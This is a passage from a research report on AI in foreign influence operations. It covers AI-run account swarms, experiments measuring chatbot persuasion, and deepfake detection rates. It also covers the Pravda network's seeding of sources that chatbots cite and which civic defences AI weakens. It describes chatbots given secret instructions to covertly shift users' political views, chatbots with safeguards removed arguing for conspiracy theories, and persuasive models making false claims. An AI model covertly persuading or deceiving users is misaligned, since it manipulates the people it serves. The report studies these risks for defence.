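We know much less about whether readers believed them. Some of the claimed successes, including a response from a member of the European Parliament, come from the operators' reports to their superiors, which they had reason to make impressive. OpenAI rated Dark Clark as Category 5, a high rating on a six-step scale, and it was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level. The scale measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts, not how many people it persuades.

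OpenAI reported similar cases earlier in the year. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) concludes that operators typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models for different stages of the work. OpenAI sees only what people do with its own products, so its reports would miss operators who run open-weight models on their own computers, as more careful operators have good reason to do.

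### Networks that imitate independent people

A human troll has to remember which of their twenty accounts is a nurse from Malmö and what she said last month. Software can keep track of thousands. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, use the word "swarm" for a network of AI-controlled accounts that:

- keep lasting identities and memories
- work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content
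- adapt as people and platforms respond
- need very little human supervision
- can operate on several platforms.

Their paper is a forecast, and they present the harms it describes as conditional. They expect swarms to find vulnerable communities, join them and stay for months, testing many versions of a message and spreading the ones that work. Swarms could also harass politicians and journalists until they withdraw from public life, or flood the web with text for chatbots to learn from.

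The harm most specific to swarms is false consensus. People reasonably treat agreement among independent strangers as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a rumour is 50 percent likely to be true, and that any stranger who comments on it is right 60 percent of the time. If ten independent strangers all say it is true, each comment multiplies the odds by 1.5, and she should end up about 98 percent sure. If one operator runs all ten accounts and would have posted the same comments whether or not the rumour was true, the comments are not evidence and she should stay at 50 percent. Each comment could be mild, well written and free of any manipulation technique, because the deception is only in how many people seem to be speaking.

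Parts of this forecast have already come true. The Holiday network in Sweden was partly run by AI, and real Swedes replied to it. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. They asked ChatGPT for code to log in automatically and manage interactions on several platforms. But nobody has documented a network with all five features. X could also still recognise Holiday's accounts as coordinated once someone had reported them.

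The effect on opinion is also unknown. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes the limits on cost and speed that held back the Russian trolls of 2016. But those trolls mostly reached people who already agreed with them, and a cheaper AI network could end up reaching the same kind of audience. Schroeder and colleagues say the harm could also be limited by factors such as growing scepticism about unverified posts, a return to trusted news outlets, and platforms' fear of losing users who are tired of bots.

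### How far a conversation moves people

The best evidence on AI influence is about conversation, because researchers can randomly assign people to it. The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes and rated it again. Control groups had no persuasive conversation.

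The average effect was 9.4 points. Conversation itself seems to increase the effect, since people who talked to the model moved by about 10 points, compared with about 7 for those who only read a 200-word message it wrote. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained.

The study also tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. The amount of information the chatbot gave mattered most. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Some common fears were exaggerated. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than half a point, and training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points.

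Training for persuasion also made models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent that reply each time. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. A hostile state therefore doesn't need access to the best chatbots, and a company's safeguards cannot stop someone who runs the small model privately.

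More persuasive chatbots also made more false claims. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling a model to invent facts did not make it more convincing. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". He attributes the false claims to chatbots eventually running out of good facts when they have to supply a great many.

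Opinions about candidates are harder to move than opinions about policies, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments before the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics. In the election experiments, a model argued for one of the two leading candidates over a few rounds of conversation. In the United States, it moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, it moved opposing voters about 10 points. Even the American effects were larger than those of typical video adverts, and about a third of the change remained more than a month later.

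Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants in these election experiments knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, and they were also being paid to listen. Neither is true of a voter who opens a chatbot to plan a holiday.

### Why chatbots beat expert persuaders

Political campaigns can already pay people to persuade voters, so it also matters whether AI is more persuasive than those people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included world-champion debaters and professional canvassers, and the best could win £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions and how much further AI moved them.

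| Persuader | Effect in points | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but it did not clearly improve their results.

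AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to the length and speed of human replies, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

That result matters for networks of fake accounts because replies on social media are short. An AI-run account that argues in brief messages would no longer outperform a champion debater, but it would argue about as well as one, and an operator could run a thousand such accounts.

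The participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

In the last experiment, AI also changed how much people gave to charity. After a conversation about Save the Children, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

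These effects mostly faded. At a follow-up a median of ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. An operation to influence a vote would therefore need to reach people shortly beforehand or keep talking to them.

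### Talking people into a conspiracy theory and out again

Most of those experiments used ordinary political positions, which people can reasonably hold, but psychological defence is also concerned with false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot whose instructions allowed it to lie then argued for or against the theory.

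The first of four experiments, with 1,092 people, used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Average belief started at 55 on a 100-point scale, rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory, and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between these changes could easily be due to chance, so the chatbot was not clearly more persuasive on average when it argued for the truth. But very large changes were more common toward the truth. Sixteen percent of people who heard the case against the theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it.

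People also liked the misleading chatbot better. They rated its arguments as stronger and said it gave them more new information, perhaps because it confirmed what they already half suspected.

The researchers then told the people who had heard the case for the theory that the chatbot had misled them, and gave them a second conversation that rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, ending almost 6 points below where it had started. So a chatbot can correct false beliefs that a chatbot has encouraged, at least when the correction comes straight away, addresses the exact false claims the person heard, and has the person's full attention. Fact-checkers rarely have any of these advantages. The result doesn't show whether the correction would have worked after people had believed the theory for a month.

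OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference in the second experiment, because standard GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily. A simple instruction to use only accurate arguments worked much better. It cut the misleading effect to 4.6 points and left the effect of arguing against the theories almost unchanged. GPT-5.2, a later model, refused to promote conspiracy theories in nearly every case. These safeguards depend on the provider wanting its chatbot to be honest, so they don't protect people from a provider that is itself misleading them.

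People were also less inclined to repeat what the misleading chatbot had told them. When Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a mock social media post, the accurate chatbot made their posts much more accurate, while the misleading one hardly changed them.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All of these experiments put people into a persuasive conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it also tries to influence them.

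They built their own chatbot platform, with web search, voice and other familiar features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People used it for four weeks so that they would get used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight weeks, from 5 August to 28 September 2026:

- The covert group (1,422 people) used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions.
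- The control group (1,106 people) used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- The overt group (632 people) also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The chatbot had secret instructions to wait for a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes, and then add one or two sentences about basic income. It could do this at most once per conversation. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

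The chatbot had far fewer chances to bring up basic income than the researchers had expected. After five weeks, it had mentioned the subject to only a third of the covert group. The researchers then gave every group a daily economics story and a list of suggested economic topics. This helped, but by the end 40 percent of the covert group had still never encountered basic income, which came up in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

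| | Covert persuasion for eight weeks | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 17 to 25 |

The overt conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert influence. The covert effect was barely statistically significant on the main measure, and the weekly surveys during the eight weeks found no effect.

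Rare exposure explains only part of the gap. Among people who heard the chatbot's argument because of the experiment, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, still far below 0.36. A passing remark is probably a much weaker message. The sentences naming basic income had a median total of 54 words in covert conversations, compared with 212 in overt ones. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments as others, but were no more persuaded.

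Timing also makes the gap look larger than it is. The researchers measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation, whereas many in the covert group had last heard about basic income days or weeks earlier. Among those who had an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect of actually hearing the argument was 0.14 standard deviations. That estimate is rough, because these people may differ from the rest, but it suggests that covert arguments have some effect at first, which then fades.

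An earlier test on the same platform supports this. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions to present social media favourably to some of them. Attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Hidden persuasion can therefore work fairly well once people are already discussing the subject.

The covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to feel that the platform was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they used it no less during the experiment and trusted it about as much. Covert persuasion may hurt a platform commercially, but the only evidence of that in this experiment is what people said they would do.

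### What the field experiment leaves open

The experiment covered only basic income, which the researchers chose because views on it should have been easy to influence. Few Americans have firm views on the issue, and politicians rarely mention it. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. Basic income also relates to money and work, which come up more often than most political topics. Only 0.04 percent of conversations on the platform were about abortion and 0.3 percent about immigration. For these reasons, covert persuasion about NATO membership would probably work even less well.

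But a determined company could do more than the researchers did. It could train the model to persuade instead of only adding an instruction, give it biased sources, or raise the topic more often and accept a higher risk of discovery, and it could do so for years. The participants had used this chatbot for only a month before the experiment began, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive information. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the effect was so small, so nobody knows how long either effect lasted.

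The experiment also tests one particular kind of attacker, a company that secretly changes its own chatbot. A foreign state usually lacks that control, so it would have to attract people to its own chatbot, talk to them through AI-run accounts, or influence the sources that other companies' chatbots use.

### How many people have to enter the conversation?

The effect on a whole population depends on how many people have a persuasive conversation as well as on how persuasive it is. A simple formula shows how the two combine:

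change in support across the population = s × e × r

Here s is the share of people who have the conversation, e is its immediate effect on them, and r is the share of that effect that remains when it matters. The illustrative figures below take e to be 21 percentage points, from the overt conversation about basic income, and r to be 40 percent after a month, close to the result of the large British study.

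| Share of people who have the conversation | Change if they vote straight away | Change if they vote a month later |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent (everyone, as in an experiment) | 21 points | 8.4 points |
| 10 percent | 2.1 points | 0.8 points |
| 1 percent | 0.2 points | 0.08 points |
| 0.1 percent | 0.02 points | 0.008 points |

An experiment that assigns everyone to talk to the chatbot measures only the first row. If 1 percent of voters talk to it, the average effect across all voters is a hundred times smaller, even though the chatbot is just as persuasive.

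We can also use the formula to compare open and covert persuasion. The covert chatbot changed support by about 1 point among everyone assigned to it. An open one would match that if about 5 percent of people talked to it, since 5 percent of 21 points is about 1 point. On the more precise attitude scale, about 9 percent would have to talk to it. A company that could get one user in ten to argue with its chatbot about politics would therefore gain little by hiding its arguments.

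In Moldova's 2024 referendum, 0.35 percent of voters could have changed the result. A chatbot with an effect of 21 points would have needed to reach only 1.7 percent of voters just before the vote to do this. But Moldovans had much firmer views about Europe than Americans have about basic income, so the effect might have been smaller. At 3 points, the chatbot would have needed to reach about 12 percent of voters. Supporters of the EU could also have used a chatbot, and the two effects might have largely cancelled out.

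The share of people who discuss elections with chatbots is hard to estimate because most available figures count conversations rather than people. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which about 0.5 percent of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. If such conversations were spread at random, about a third of users who have ten conversations a week would have at least one about elections or voting over eight weeks.

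Political conversations with chatbots are probably concentrated among fewer people. In the field experiment, the covert group averaged about 2.2 conversations per person that mentioned basic income. If these had been spread at random, roughly 89 percent of the group would have had at least one, but only 60 percent did. The people who raise politics with a chatbot also tend to care about it most, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change.

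A hostile operator can use AI-run accounts to start conversations on a subject instead of waiting for people to raise it. The three forms of AI influence could then combine, with cheap videos attracting an audience, accounts replying to people who comment, and some replies turning into long arguments. Nobody has yet measured how many people who answer such accounts stay for the six or seven exchanges that the experiments rely on, or whether an argument with a stranger on X persuades people as much as a conversation they are paid to have.

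## Which parts of the existing defence rest on conditions that AI removes?

AI undermines defences that depend on spotting a fake by eye, noticing a foreigner's mistakes or reading what an attacker publishes. It weakens the habit of asking where something came from much less, provided people trace it to a source they already have reason to trust.

The national programmes developed while people still made propaganda by hand. Six conditions of that time helped defenders, often without anyone planning it.

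| Condition | Defence that relies on it | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes carry visible flaws | Lessons in spotting fake pictures and videos | Only weakly |
| Small languages deter outsiders | Native speakers who notice odd phrasing | Probably much less than before |
| Labour limits volume and variety | Analysts who match copied text and reused accounts | Partly, because operators still reuse accounts |
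| Messages are public | Monitoring and public rebuttal | Not for chatbot conversations |
| Checking elsewhere leads to independent sources | The checking habits that schools teach | Usually, but less for obscure or recent claims |
| Manipulation uses recognisable tricks | Prebunking of techniques | Not when a chatbot argues with facts |

### Fakes carry visible flaws

Fourth graders at a primary school in Helsinki learn to identify AI-generated pictures and videos, according to The Washington Times (2026). The lesson is useful only as long as children that age can see the difference between AI-generated images and real ones.

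*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested adults, mostly students at technical universities, on the kind of video that could be used to fake a politician's statement. Each five-second silent clip showed one person speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio. Participants recognised 52.6 percent of the AI clips as fake, compared with 74.5 and 69.8 percent of the fakes in two collections made with older methods, such as face swapping.

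The paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", overstates its results. The students called real clips fake 24 percent of the time and AI clips fake about twice as often, so they still had some ability to tell them apart. On the d′ measure used earlier for prebunking, they scored about 0.8, compared with 1.1 and 1.3 for the older collections.

But detection rates varied widely between video models. Participants caught 76.5 percent of the clips from Grok Imagine but only 25.2 percent of those that LTX 2.3 made from a starting photograph, about as often as they doubted real footage. Anyone can download LTX 2.3, and it makes a clip in about three minutes on one expensive graphics card. A forger can choose the model whose clips people are worst at spotting, so the results for the best fakes matter more than the average.

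Other tests found similar or worse performance. *Synthetic Realities* (2026) showed 87 people historical, cinematic and nature clips. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) asked 212 students and 13 AI specialists to judge 22 clips. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers judged footage of crises and could also answer "uncertain".

| Test | AI clips that people called AI | Real clips that people called AI |
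|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | 52.6% | 24.0% |
| *Synthetic Realities*, clips made from a photograph | 79% | 36% |
| *Synthetic Realities*, clips made from a text description | 43% | 36% |
| *Reality Perception Gap* | 44.5% | 33.1% |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | 60.3% | At most 28.1% |

The two tests that report results for each method differ on which kind of fake is harder to spot. Clips made from a photograph were the easiest to spot in *Synthetic Realities* but among the hardest for Shykula's students, probably because the researchers used different models. A school that taught pupils which kind of fake is easiest to spot would have to update the lesson every year as the models changed.

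People are no better with text. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies and found that accuracy was mostly close to chance. People did best with voices and worst with text. Americans asked to tell social media bots from humans performed at about chance. In one experiment, women who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot identified it correctly 85 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for those who had not been told. Only 21 people took part, but the result suggests that detection depends partly on whether people consider that they might be talking to a chatbot.

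Even older AI systems often deceive people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people took GPT-4o for a human 77 percent of the time after a five-minute conversation, and another in which they accepted a cloned voice as the real speaker's 80 percent of the time. A voice that people know well may be harder to fake. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that its listeners had never heard the original speakers, whereas we know the voices of partners and close friends in detail. This familiarity would protect people from a fraudster imitating a relative more than it would protect voters from a fake recording of a candidate they have heard a few times.

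Training people to detect fakes would also have to cover each medium separately. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that people recognised synthetic faces and voices at better than chance, but that skill at one did not carry over to the other.

Software can still find traces that people can't see, including in the LTX clips that fooled the students, but only if it has been trained on similar fakes. One detector's score fell from 94 on older fakes to 50 on the new ones, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. When Shykula and colleagues retrained another detector on clips from a single newer model, it scored at least 93 on three of the four commercial video generators. Retraining it on clips from a second model barely helped, and using a third made it worse. A newsroom therefore can't know in advance whether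 its detector will work on the next fake.

Tracing a picture to its source works no matter how realistic the picture is. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) studied a Reddit forum whose members judge together whether something is real. The group was right on 72 percent of the 285 posts with a known answer. About 70 percent of the reasons people gave concerned how the item looked or sounded, and only 4 percent involved tracing its source. Summaries of the discussions mentioned the source about four times as often, so groups seem to pick out this better evidence once someone has found it. The Helsinki pupils would probably learn more from finding out who first posted a video than from looking for odd hands.

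### Small languages deter outsiders

Researchers at NATO StratCom COE found that Finnish-language Twitter had been comparatively free of coordinated fake activity, partly because the language is complex. Only about 5.5 million people speak Finnish, and few outsiders write it well. While Russia was trying to discredit Finland's bid for NATO membership, the clumsy Finnish of pro-Russian accounts became a running joke. Canada's National Observer quotes a Yle headline, "Finnish grammar foils pro-Russia trolls". The researchers warned that AI might remove the protection the language provides.

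AI can probably now write smaller languages well enough to pass as a native speaker, though the evidence is indirect. The partly AI-run Holiday network's Swedish was at least good enough to draw replies from real Swedes. In the best test of readers in a smaller language, which Ramos reviewed, 576 Hungarian speakers judged whether a person or an AI had written a story and were right 66 percent of the time. That is better than most results for English, so AI text may still be easier to spot in Hungarian. But a third of the judgements were wrong, and a short comment offers fewer clues than a story. Nobody seems to have run a similar test in Estonian or Icelandic.

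Some operators don't try to write well. The Russian Pravda network publishes in languages with as few speakers as Irish, according to the AI Incident Database, but Nordic fact-checkers found that its articles were often poorly machine-translated. The next part of this section explains why an operation might publish such text.

The Estonian language never protected the country's many Russian speakers from Russian influence operations. DFRLab's *Fabricated EU economic loss counter used to undermine sanctions support in Estonia* (2026) describes a website that showed invented figures for what sanctions had cost Europe. An activist promoted the site before the local elections of October 2025, and DFRLab thinks the story was meant to turn Russian speakers against Estonia's foreign policy. The Global Disinformation Index (2026) reports that Propastop, a blog run by Estonian volunteers, counted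 1,799 articles in three months on the Pravda network's Estonian site, which carries Russian state media and Telegram posts to the same audience. AI translation changes little for these readers, but it matters more for the Estonian-speaking majority, whom Russian operators once found hard to reach.

Small languages also have weaker defences. The *MULTIDISIN Policy Report* finds that they get the least platform moderation and the worst fact-checking and language software, so false content can circulate in them longest. Finland has good fact-checkers, but a platform's moderation team may have very few people who read Finnish. If AI has made Finnish easy to write, Finns have lost some of the protection their language gave them without gaining the moderation that English speakers get.

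People in small communities can still check whether someone posting online is real, even if the posts are in perfect grammar. In a town of 5,000 people, someone can ask whether anybody has met the nurse who keeps posting about the hospital.

### Labour limits volume and variety

If 300 fake accounts share 50 prepared texts, each text appears six times on average, and an analyst can find the network by searching for identical sentences. A language model can write a different text for each account at almost no cost. Ferrara's *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) expects defenders to move from identifying a few fakes to managing a constant stream of plausible variations, which operators can test against each other. The paper is mainly conceptual, so it does not show how many operators work this way.

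Many of the influence operations that investigators catch still reuse accounts or post in patterns that give them away. Alliance4Europe found that at least seven accounts that had amplified a Russian operation before Hungary's 2026 election reappeared in a campaign against Armenia. Many accounts in the Doppelganger operation carried traces of earlier cryptocurrency promotion, so the operators had probably bought them second-hand. When the Pravda network covered the French protests of October 2026, nine in ten of its copies appeared within five minutes of the original, a pattern that no group of independent editors would produce.

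AI has made posts cheap to write, but an account with a believable history, a web domain and a way to pay for them still cost money. Operators therefore have a reason to reuse them even when every post is different. Analysts will do much better looking for shared servers, payments and posting times than searching for repeated sentences.

These examples may be too encouraging, because investigators mostly catch careless operators. If investigators can no longer use copied text as a clue, careful operators will probably become harder to find, while the figures for careless ones will probably hardly change.

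### Messages are public

Researchers could report Matryoshka's videos in Sweden because anyone could open X and watch them. But normally only the user and the company that runs the service can see a chatbot conversation.

Private messaging had already weakened this condition. Taiwan's Cofacts can still answer the messages that people forward to it, because the same rumour reaches thousands of people in the same words. A chatbot may give each person a different answer. In spring 2025, fact-checkers asked ChatGPT in Danish why a child had walked across the border from Finland to Russia. Källkritikbyrån's *Så infiltrerar ryska propagandasidor AI-chattbottar i Norden* (2025) reports that the first answer agreed with Finnish news coverage. In May the answer was closer to the version in Russian media, in which the boy was dissatisfied with life in Finland. If someone forwarded the second answer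 to a fact-checker, the fact-checker might not be able to reproduce it.

AI also weakens public rebuttal. Ferrara notes that corrections rely on shared exposure, meaning the rebuttal reaches the people who saw the claim. If a chatbot gives a farmer one argument against the EU and a student another, a ministry has no single rumour to answer.

Outsiders can still question a chatbot. The covert chatbot in the eight-week American field experiment mentioned its subject in 3.4 percent of conversations. If the conversations were independent, an auditor would need about 90 ordinary ones for a 95 percent chance of seeing a mention. Recognising the mention as covert influence would be harder, because one or two sentences about basic income look like a normal answer. The auditor would have to ask about the subject from many accounts that state different opinions and check whether the answers consistently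 leaned one way. An audit could miss a chatbot that slanted its answers only for certain users.

The provider can search its own logs, which is how OpenAI found the Russian and Iranian operators described earlier. This guards against customers who misuse a chatbot, but not against misuse by the provider itself.

### Checking elsewhere leads to independent sources

The most useful advice in media literacy courses is to leave a suspicious page and see what others report. But someone who does this by asking a chatbot may be sent to another unreliable source. When asked in spring 2025 whether a Danish pilot had died in Ukraine, Microsoft Copilot answered "yes" and linked only to the Danish site of the Pravda network. The story was false, and the Danish defence minister had publicly denied it.

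The Pravda network is a group of websites, unrelated to the Russian newspapers of that name, that VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. A company in occupied Crimea created it. The sites copy articles from Russian state media and Telegram channels, translate them by machine and publish them under web addresses that look national. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* puts the network's output at about 3.6 million articles across 150 domains. Hardly anyone reads the sites directly. Some pages have around 1,000 visitors a month, while the site of the Russian broadcaster RT has more than 14.4 million visits, according to figures DW quotes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites.

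One explanation is that the articles are meant for machines, a practice critics call LLM grooming. Companies could train new models on the articles, or a chatbot could find them when it searches the web for an answer. The second route is easier to observe because the chatbot may show a link. Magnus Sahlgren of AI Sweden, a national research centre, told the fact-checkers that it is hard to tell which route led to a given answer.

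Researchers disagree about how often chatbots repeat the network's claims.

| Test | What the testers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Ten chatbots, about false claims the network had spread | 33.5% repeated the claim, 48.2% identified it as disinformation, 18.2% were inconclusive |
| Nordic fact-checkers, April 2025 | Three chatbots, twelve questions in four languages | Most answers rejected the claim |
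| *Misinformation Review*, 2025 | Four chatbots, 13 questions, from Manchester and Bern | 5% repeated disinformation, 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2025 | Four chatbots, over 300 questions in five languages | Russian propaganda in about one in five answers |

Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) helped make NewsGuard's figure well known. A University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025) argues that the *Misinformation Review* study leaves little support for the grooming theory. It also reports its own test of two of NewsGuard's questions, in which ChatGPT and Copilot called the claims in both false and linked to fact-checks.

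Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the questions asked and in what the testers counted. Euronews' *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds* (2025) reports that Russian sources appeared more often when the institute's questions were biased or malicious, such as a request for evidence that Ukrainian refugees were plotting terrorist attacks. A chatbot can also cite such sources in an accurate answer, as ChatGPT did when it cited several Pravda articles in its first account of the Finnish boy.

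None of the tests used a sample of the questions people ask. If one question in 1,000 concerned a claim like those tested, a 5 percent error rate would mean one false answer in 20,000, and NewsGuard's rate would mean one in about 3,000. An individual user would rarely see one at either rate, but a company that answers hundreds of millions of questions a day would give many every day.

Which false claims chatbots repeat matters more than how often they repeat them on average. Sophia Freuden of the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, told the Nordic fact-checkers that chatbots gave well-sourced answers about the massacre in Bucha but were far more likely to cite Pravda on niche subjects, such as missile strikes on the city of Sumy. A chatbot can find hundreds of rebuttals of a famous lie, but possibly none of a new one. A rumour about ballot boxes in one Latvian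 town would be recent, obscure and in a language with few speakers, so a chatbot could easily find the false report before any correction.

The choice of chatbot also makes a difference. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes a benchmark in which the Institute of the Estonian Language put 75 questions in three languages to 60 models. Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest and Mistral's were in the bottom third. A Claude model marked the answers and may have favoured a style like its own, although experts from Propastop checked its marking. An earlier Baltic test, Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), found two Pravda articles among the sources Claude listed and one among Grok's. The results could both be right, since a model can correctly identify a claim as false while its search tool still returns a bad page.

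Companies can block known addresses, but the network keeps creating new ones. In the Nordic test, ChatGPT refused to link to the older Pravda sites and then linked to newer ones. People who avoid chatbots can still encounter the sites through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes how Wikipedia's contributors had used them as sources. Researchers counted about 1,900 links, but 1,502 were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions, so someone reading in Swedish or English would rarely see one.

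Checking elsewhere therefore still works for most claims, but counting how many sites report them doesn't. Before Germany's February 2025 election, the Russian operation Storm-1516 registered more than 100 fake news sites with German names, according to Alliance4Europe. If five of these sites copy one Telegram post, they are still one source. A reader who opens the chatbot's link, or goes straight to a newspaper or authority they already know, avoids mistaking copies for independent reports. The Dane could have seen from the link that the only source was a site they had never heard of.

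### Manipulation uses recognisable tricks

The most persuasive chatbots in the large British study mostly supplied facts and evidence. A prebunking video about fearmongering gives viewers no reason to doubt a calm paragraph of statistics.

Some of those statistics are wrong, and checking could expose them, but it would take a long time. The chatbots that argued against expert human persuaders made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. If 62 percent of them were accurate, the figure for one GPT-4o model in the British study, about 23 would be true and 14 false. Checking them all at two minutes each would take over an hour, several times as long as the conversation. A user who disbelieved everything instead would also reject the 23 true claims.

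Checking a few claims at random is more practical. If 62 percent of a chatbot's claims are accurate, a person who checks three would find at least one false claim about 76 percent of the time. Finding one shows that the chatbot is unreliable, but not which of its other claims are wrong. Random checks also can't expose a chatbot that presents only true facts favouring one side, as a good human lobbyist does. The user would need to know what the chatbot had left out and who wanted them persuaded, and no list of manipulation techniques contains that information.

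### Genuine evidence that people dismiss as AI-made

In all the video tests, people also called a good deal of real footage fake. This error would matter more outside the tests, where most footage is still real. Suppose someone sees 95 real clips and 5 AI clips, and judges them as Shykula's students did. They would call about 3 of the AI clips and about 23 of the real ones fake, so about nine in ten of the clips they called fake would be real. People are probably less suspicious in daily life than in a test where half of the clips are fake, but a lesson about deepfakes could easily make them more suspicious.

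The Reddit forum shows this happening over time. Its members wrongly called 55 real posts AI-made and missed 24 AI posts. The odds that they would misjudge a real post rose by about 16 percent a month, while their success with AI posts seemed to improve at a similar rate. After a year of practice the group had apparently become more suspicious, but Elmas found no clear change in its overall accuracy.

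Experiments suggest that fakes can do harm even when few people believe them. In 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed British participants a deepfake of Barack Obama. It left more people uncertain than deceived, and those who were uncertain trusted news on social media less. Politicians can exploit such doubt to escape blame, a benefit scholars call the liar's dividend. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans and found that politicians gained support when they falsely dismissed a written report of a scandal as misinformation. These denials did not increase support when people saw the scandal on video. But the experiments predate today's video models, so video may no longer offer the same protection.

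A study of the war in Sudan is a useful test of what people do when the doubt is real. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, looked at how people responded to three disputed items:

- In 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol said that a damaging recording of him was AI-made, although it was authentic. Of the 105 popular comments on his statement, 91 percent distrusted it and 2 percent believed it.
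- In 2024 an Israeli presenter posted a fake recording of the army's leader, General Burhan. About 82 percent of 106 popular comments distrusted the post and 9 percent trusted it.
- Early in the war, the army's supporters spread a claim that the rival commander, known as Hemedti, was dead and that new footage of him was fake. Of 378 people who had seen a later video of him, 47 percent distrusted it or were unsure, although he was alive.

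People were therefore right about the first two items without being especially good at recognising AI. Only about 10 percent of the reasons they gave for distrusting the Burhan recording mentioned AI, while 37 percent concerned the person who posted it. Ardol's critics did better, with many arguing that AI could not yet produce overlapping voices, private jokes and local slang. That argument was reasonable in 2023 but is much weaker now.

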